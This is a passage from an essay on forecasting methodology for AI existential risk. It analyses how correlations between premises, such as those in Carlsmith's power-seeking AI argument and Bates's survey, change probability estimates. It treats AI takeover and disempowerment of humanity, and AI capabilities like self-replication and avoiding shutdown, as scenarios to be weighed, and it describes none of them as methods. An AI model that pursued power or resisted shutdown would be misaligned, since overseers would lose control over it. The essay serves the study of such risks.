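Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing aligned AI and existential risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that a state in which nobody deploys such systems is important, and that his report could have emphasised it more. Lifland answered that even if one considers only obvious catastrophes, it helps to know which states of the world would be stable enough to prevent them.

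That seems right for the long run. It is less convincing for an estimate with a deadline, because humanity could reach 2070 without having suffered a catastrophe or achieved lasting safety. Counting every outcome except lasting safety as doom would therefore overestimate the risk by that date. Lifland's argument is more useful for checking the later premises, especially the one about high-impact failures, to which Lifland gave 90% and Carlsmith gave 65%.

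### The charge against pessimists

If long lists of requirements can make catastrophe look too unlikely, they can do the same to survival. One critic has described a reverse multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many separate ways for an outcome to happen, slightly overestimates the probability of each, and adds them up. For example, if ten mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe each have a 2% probability, the total risk is 20%. Estimating each at 5% raises the total to 50%, though no single estimate looks alarming.

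The critic says that people rarely write out such a sum. More often, they call the case for catastrophe "disjunctive", meaning that there are many ways for it to happen, and leave the listener to imagine a high total. The remark is mistaken only if the separate routes are less likely than the speaker assumes, or overlap so much that adding their probabilities counts the same worlds twice.

The multiple-stage fallacy objection applies here too, with survival in place of catastrophe. Each new route to catastrophe is one more thing humanity has to avoid, so a long list of routes is also a long list of requirements for survival. Harms's remark that the story in which humans stay in power is vulnerable from many directions could describe either list, and it deserves the same scrutiny as Carlsmith's premises.

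In the fictional dialogue that splits a claim into 24 parts, a pessimist argues that developers can correct AI systems only while the systems are weaker than people. Two dozen things might change once the systems are stronger, and even if the developers foresee three-quarters of them, some of their solutions will fail on the first attempt that matters. An optimist asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy, since it makes success look hopeless by treating it as two dozen separate achievements. One could have argued in the same way that nobody would build a good image generator, because it would have to learn to draw hands, draw birds and choose pleasing colours. But these problems were not independent, and the same general training solved them together.

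In the dialogue, the pessimist calls the question stupid and never answers it, but some readers did. One pointed out that nobody built a good image generator on the first attempt. The early ones produced bizarre pictures, and developers could keep improving them because a bad picture does no harm. The pessimist's argument is about a situation where the first serious failure is fatal, so success after many harmless failures is weak evidence against it.

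That reply supports the claim that the first attempt matters. It doesn't show that the two dozen problems are independent, and a pessimist who wants to multiply still needs a probability for solving each problem given success with the others. Another reader suggested a way to get evidence about this while the stakes are low. If developers keep fixing problems only after they appear, they have shown that they can repair failures but not prevent them, and they will probably miss the next one too. If they have foreseen every problem, there is more reason to hope that they will foresee the dangerous ones.

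A pessimist can also argue without the long list of requirements for survival. Soares did not reach 77% by counting them, so someone who wants to lower his estimate has to dispute his reasons for thinking that alignment is hard and that the world will handle it badly.

A third reader raised a possibility that the pessimist's list leaves out. If people keep getting better at containing AI systems, a system that could take over today might be unable to do so in a few years. The fatal threshold would keep rising, and AI might never cross it. Humanity would then survive without solving the two dozen problems in advance. The reader thought containing superintelligence was about as doubtful as aligning it, at least without a pause in development. But even a doubtful route adds to the chance of survival, so the pessimist has to give it a probability, just as Carlsmith has to give one to q.

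## Building the correlations into the estimate

An estimate can use conditional probabilities throughout and still contain an independence assumption. This usually happens when someone gives each premise a range instead of a single figure. A computer draws one value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If it draws each value separately, a high value for one premise doesn't make a high value for another more likely.

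### What separate sampling leaves out

Let X and Y be the uncertain probabilities of two premises, and let E[X] be the average of X over all the draws. The *covariance* of X and Y measures whether they tend to be high together and low together:

Cov(X,Y) = E[(X − E[X]) × (Y − E[Y])]

A draw adds to the covariance if both values are above their averages or both are below, and subtracts from it if they are on opposite sides. Multiplying out the brackets gives E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], so

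E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X,Y)

The average of the products equals the product of the averages only if the covariance is zero. Separate sampling makes the covariance zero in the estimate, even if the true covariance is not.

For example, suppose X and Y are each equally likely to be 20% or 80%. Each averages 50% and is always 30 points from that average, so their covariance can be as high as 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 or as low as −0.09.

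| How the inputs vary | Possible products | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 4%, 16%, 16%, 64% | 25% |
| Together | 4%, 64% | 34% |
| Oppositely | 16%, 16% | 16% |

The chain rule also gives 34% for inputs that move together, if the second premise's probability is conditional on the first. Of 1,000 cases, 500 have both inputs at 80% and 500 have both at 20%. The first premise is true in 400 of the high cases and 100 of the low ones, so four-fifths of the cases in which it is true are high cases. When the first premise is true, the second therefore has a probability of 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 68%, and the chain rule gives 50% × 68% = 34%. Using the second premise's average over all 1,000 cases, 50%, would give 25%.

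An estimator can also correct for the correlation twice. Suppose they have already worked out the 68%, then give it a range of 38% to 98% and correlate it with the first input. The average product rises to 43%, which is too high because the 68% already includes the effect of the link. Sampling the two inputs independently around 50% and 68% would have given the right average, 34%, but would have made extreme totals look too rare. Before adding a correlation, the estimator therefore needs to know whether the ranges are centred on figures that already allow for it.

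This affects how to read Carlsmith's range of about 1% to about 40%. His report doesn't list the low-end and high-end premise probabilities behind it, but a total of 1% implies an average of about 46% per premise, and a total of 40% implies about 86%.

Suppose each of the six probabilities is equally likely to be 46% or 86%. If each is drawn separately, all six land at the same end only one time in 32, and the average total is about 8%. If they move together, every total is either about 1% or about 40%, and the average is about 20%. Neither average is a better estimate of the risk than Carlsmith's 5%, since he doesn't consider the two ends equally likely and he meant his central figures to be conditional. But if one outlook drives all his answers, the range from 1% to 40% describes his uncertainty better than the narrower range he got by sampling.

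### An attempt to "dissolve" the risk

Bates's 2022 essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* used separate sampling to reach a best estimate of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. The essay was entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation whose own estimate was 15% if AGI is invented.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's premises but assumed the invention of AGI, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately give an AGI a catastrophic task.

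| Question, given the ones above | Average of all answers | Average of experts' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| No deliberate catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| Exposure to inputs that give AGI the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Permanent disempowerment of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
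| Existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| *Product of the averages* | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| *Average when asked directly* | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates then used a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. The program picked one answer to each question at random, so the figure for incentives might come from one respondent and the figure for alignment from another. It multiplied the six answers and repeated the process 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more.

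The products are so often low because one low answer is enough to pull the product down, and no high answer can make up for it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% doesn't raise that. Bates thinks people miss this when they reason about a chain of uncertain probabilities, and assume that high and low answers will cancel out.

The mechanism is real, but it does not lead to 1.6%. That figure is a *geometric mean of odds*, found by converting each of the 5,000 products to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the odds together, taking the 5,000th root, and converting the result back to a probability. If the products are the risks in different worlds we might live in, the overall risk is their plain average, which is about 9.7%. That average cannot be as low as 1.6%, because the 5% of products at or above 50% alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points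 to it.

A reader of the essay illustrated the difference with two coins. One is fair, and the other is equally likely to be a coin that lands heads 2% of the time or one that lands heads 98% of the time. You win if both land heads. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so the right figure for a bet is the average, 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. Bates replied that this kind of mean is well supported as a way to combine forecasts, and that any single figure matters less than the whole distribution. The first point is true when several people forecast the same event.

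The independence objection is about mixing answers from different people. Another reader imagined two respondents, one who gives every step 10% and another who gives every step 99%. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of only 2.6%. The reader argued that two people who differ so consistently probably have different models of the world, and that if the pessimist is wrong about the first step, we should trust the pessimist less on the rest.

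Bates called this the strongest argument against the method and gave two replies. The first was that the survey answers were more correlated than chance would predict, but most of the correlation involved the alignment question. The second was that merging closely related steps, reducing six to four, gave broadly similar results. Neither reply is very strong, because correlations that look modest for each pair can add up to a large effect on a product of six, and merging steps does not account for correlations between the four that remain.

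A better test is to keep each person's six answers together, multiply them, and average the results. Bates did this in response to a further comment and got 17.3%. The 9.7% from the mixed answers is almost exactly the product of the six plain averages, as the covariance formula predicts, so the average could have been calculated without the 5,000 simulations. The correlations that mixing removed account for almost all of the gap between 9.7% and 17.3%, and a few missing answers account for small differences. The nine reviewers of Carlsmith's report show a similar gap, between 5.6% and 11.2%.

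Bates accepted that correlation might lower the result by about half, and considered this tolerable when the uncertainty covers a factor of ten or more. That might be acceptable in a rough survey of opinion, but it affects the comparison with the Future Fund's estimate of 15%. With the plain average and each person's answers kept together, the survey result is 17.3%, slightly above the fund's figure, so it gives no reason to think the risk is much lower than the fund believed. Mixing different people's answers would make more sense if the correlations came from a bad habit, such as answering low to everything, but this would need evidence, because people with coherent views would produce the same pattern.

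### Sampling the inputs jointly

The simplest way to fix the survey method is to take all of one respondent's answers in each draw. This preserves the covariance in the data, so nobody has to estimate it.

If one person has given a range for each premise, the program can instead draw a single number between 0 and 100 to represent a general outlook and use it as the percentile for every premise. If it draws 30, each premise gets the 30th percentile of its distribution. This makes the inputs move together perfectly. For a weaker link, the program can combine the general draw with a separate draw for each premise. If a factor makes one premise more likely and another less likely, the program has to reverse the percentile for one of them, so that a draw of 30 becomes 70.

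Joint sampling takes little programming but a lot of judgement. Six premises form 15 pairs, and each pair may have a different correlation. There are no data for measuring these correlations for AI, so the estimator has to guess them or assume they are all equal. Even the right figures for every pair do not determine how often all the premises are true together, as Bernstein's four cards showed. Joint sampling is therefore most useful for finding out whether correlation matters. If the overall probability hardly changes between no correlation and a strong one, there is no need to argue about the exact strength.

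### Drawing the links as a network

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram with an arrow from each factor to whatever depends on it directly. Each item in the diagram has a table giving its probability for every combination of the factors that point to it. The probability of a catastrophe is the sum of the probabilities, calculated from these tables, of every combination of outcomes for all the items that ends in catastrophe.

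The tables can be large. Describing all 64 combinations of six true or false premises takes 63 probabilities (the last follows from the others). Carlsmith needs only six because he follows a single path, on which every premise is true. A network can also cover the paths on which a premise is false, so it can include other routes to catastrophe. Omitting arrows keeps the number of probabilities manageable. Each missing arrow is an assumption of independence, but readers can see it and object to it.

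The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project has built a map of this kind for AI, starting from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements in the field. Bates expected it to do so much better than the survey that repeating the survey would waste resources. A detailed map is a better place to look for missing links than a list of six premises. But each added arrow requires people to estimate probabilities for more situations that nobody has seen, and they may under-update in each one. A large network can also be hard to check, because a reader who disagrees with the answer may have to search through hundreds of figures.

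Two risk models from 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki's formula and the survival stories of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, avoid this by using short chains of conditional probabilities. But a chain doesn't show why a later figure has the value it has, so someone who revises the first figure in response to news has to work out, outside the model, how much to revise the others.

### Asking for conditional forecasts

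One way to get the figures for a network is to ask forecasters for conditional probabilities directly. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, has tried this for AI risk. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts for what they describe as simplified Bayesian networks of forecasting questions. The study involved 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled general forecasters. Its final question was whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

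Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series of questions, lets anyone forecast that outcome, four nearer-term indicators of it, and the outcome conditional on each indicator. Someone who gives an indicator a 30% chance, and puts the risk at 10% if it happens and 1% if it does not, is committed to a total risk of 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 3.7%. If the same person's direct forecast is 1%, their forecasts are inconsistent and they need to revise at least one.

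In 2023, the institute also brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an eight-week project, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their views on the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. By the end, the median forecast was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. One of the best questions was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI had dangerous capabilities like replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

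Asking about one condition at a time leaves out how the conditions are related. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its indicators are presumably not independent, and that it does not know how people would update if several of them happened. The combined update can depend heavily on how the indicators are related. Suppose the risk is 5% and either of two indicators alone would multiply the odds by four, raising the risk to 17%. If the indicators are two signs of the same thing and always occur together, seeing both still raises the risk only to 17%. If they are separate pieces of evidence, seeing both multiplies the odds by 16 and raises the risk to 46%.

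Forecasters could answer questions about combinations of indicators, but four yes-or-no indicators already produce 16 combinations. Also, no one can score a conditional forecast if its condition never comes true, so the estimates for the most alarming scenarios may never be tested.

Still, these forecasts could provide needed evidence about under-updating. Most of the institute's questions for the 22 participants will be settled in 2030. If people who forecast 10% conditional on an event move to 25% when it happens, without much other news, they under-updated when they were only supposing it. Zhao and colleagues found something like this with election results, but nobody has yet shown how large the effect is among experienced forecasters thinking about AI.

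### Making the shared factor a premise

For someone who wants to improve a short list of premises without building a network, the best method is usually to pick the one factor that links them most strongly and add it. Call the factor F. Then

P(all premises true) = P(F) × P(all true | F) + P(not F) × P(all true | not F)

The estimator goes through the list twice, once supposing that F is true and once that it is false, as in the example of Trump as a very effective campaigner. The probabilities in each run must still be conditional on the earlier premises. But because F is supposed explicitly, the estimator can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much the early premises reveal about F instead of having to judge it.

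Carlsmith asked Soares for roughly this kind of breakdown in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He asked how optimistic Soares would be if take-off were slower, if it were harder for one system to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, or if there were a bigger gap between AGI and AI that can build lethal nanotechnology. The published summary of the reply explains why Soares thinks such advantages will be available, but gives no figures for the other cases. Those figures would have shown how much of the difference between 5% and 77% comes from take-off and how much would remain if they agreed about it.

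Take-off speed is a natural factor to use for Carlsmith's argument because it affects three of his premises. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a fast take-off if APS systems become feasible. The figures in the next table are illustrative, chosen so that the average for each premise, weighted 25% to 75%, equals Carlsmith's 2021 figure.

| Premise | Fast take-off (25%) | Gradual take-off (75%) | Plain average | Correct conditional probability |
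|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | 70% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 95% | 55% | 65% | 72.5% |
| Disempowerment | 85% | 25% | 40% | 59% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 27.9% | 2.0% | 5.1% | 8.5% |

The total is 0.25 × 27.9% + 0.75 × 2.0%, or 8.5%, compared with 5.1% for the product of the plain averages. The difference comes from the premises about high-impact failures and disempowerment. If alignment is difficult, the probability of a fast take-off rises from 25% to 44%, which makes high-impact failures more likely. If those failures also happen, the probability of a fast take-off rises to 57%, so the probability of disempowerment should be 59% instead of 40%.

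Carlsmith meant his 65% and 40% to be conditional on the earlier premises. If they are, they already allow for the shift towards a fast take-off, and his total should stay at 5.1% rather than rise to 8.5%. The figures for the two kinds of take-off must then be lower than those in the table. For example, the probability of high-impact failures could be 92% with a fast take-off and 44% without one, and the probability of disempowerment 55% and about 16%.

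Readers can now judge a more specific claim than the original 40%: if take-off is fast, alignment is hard, and misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, the chance that they go on to disempower humanity is only about 55%. Someone who would put that chance at 85% has a reason to think the original 40% was too low, and can defend it with evidence about AI without appealing to the multiple-stage fallacy.

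The chance of a fast take-off is itself uncertain. With the same figures for each kind of take-off, a 10% chance of a fast one gives a total of 4.6%, and a 50% chance gives 15.0%. Disagreement about take-off can therefore change the total more than ignoring the correlation does. This is a good reason to show take-off as a separate factor, since two people who both write "40%" for disempowerment may have very different expectations about take-off.

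Accounting for one factor doesn't remove the correlations that other factors cause. If governments are either competent or incompetent across the board, the later premises will be linked even among worlds with the same take-off speed. But with two factors of two values each, the estimator must go through the list of premises four times, and with three factors, eight times. Few people can give eight carefully considered answers about disempowerment, so it makes sense to stop adding factors once another would change the overall probability by less than the estimator's ordinary uncertainty.

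### Cross-checks

Estimators can sometimes discover wrong inputs, which none of these methods can detect, by comparing the result with a different estimate of the same probability. The obvious choice is a direct guess, preferably written down before starting on the premises. In the survey by Bates, the direct estimates averaged 23.2%, while the product of the average answers was 18.7%. Among the experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

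Bates took these as signs that people's answers were consistent. Both gaps are in the direction Soares would predict, but multiplying averages ignores the correlation between people's answers, and this also makes the product too low. A fairer check would compare each person's direct guess with that person's own product.

*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests another comparison, in which you put your own probabilities into someone else's way of splitting up the question. An optimist could do this with a pessimist's list of what humanity needs to survive, and check whether the answer fits the optimist's own estimate of catastrophe. Carlsmith found it "at least somewhat helpful" to check his six premises against shorter and more positively worded versions. But he adjusted his figures to make the versions agree, and such agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement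 between answers given separately.

The estimate with take-off speed, which totals 8.5%, can also be restated as a 72% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe by 2070 if take-off is fast and a 98% chance if it is gradual. Both figures include the 35% chance that APS systems don't become feasible in time. If the systems do become feasible, the chances are 57% and 97%. Someone who expects a gradual take-off but thinks 97% is far too high can't lower it by changing the probability of a fast take-off. They would have to raise at least one of the figures for a gradual take-off, such as the 30% for alignment difficulty or the 25% for disempowerment, or add a route to catastrophe that the list leaves out.
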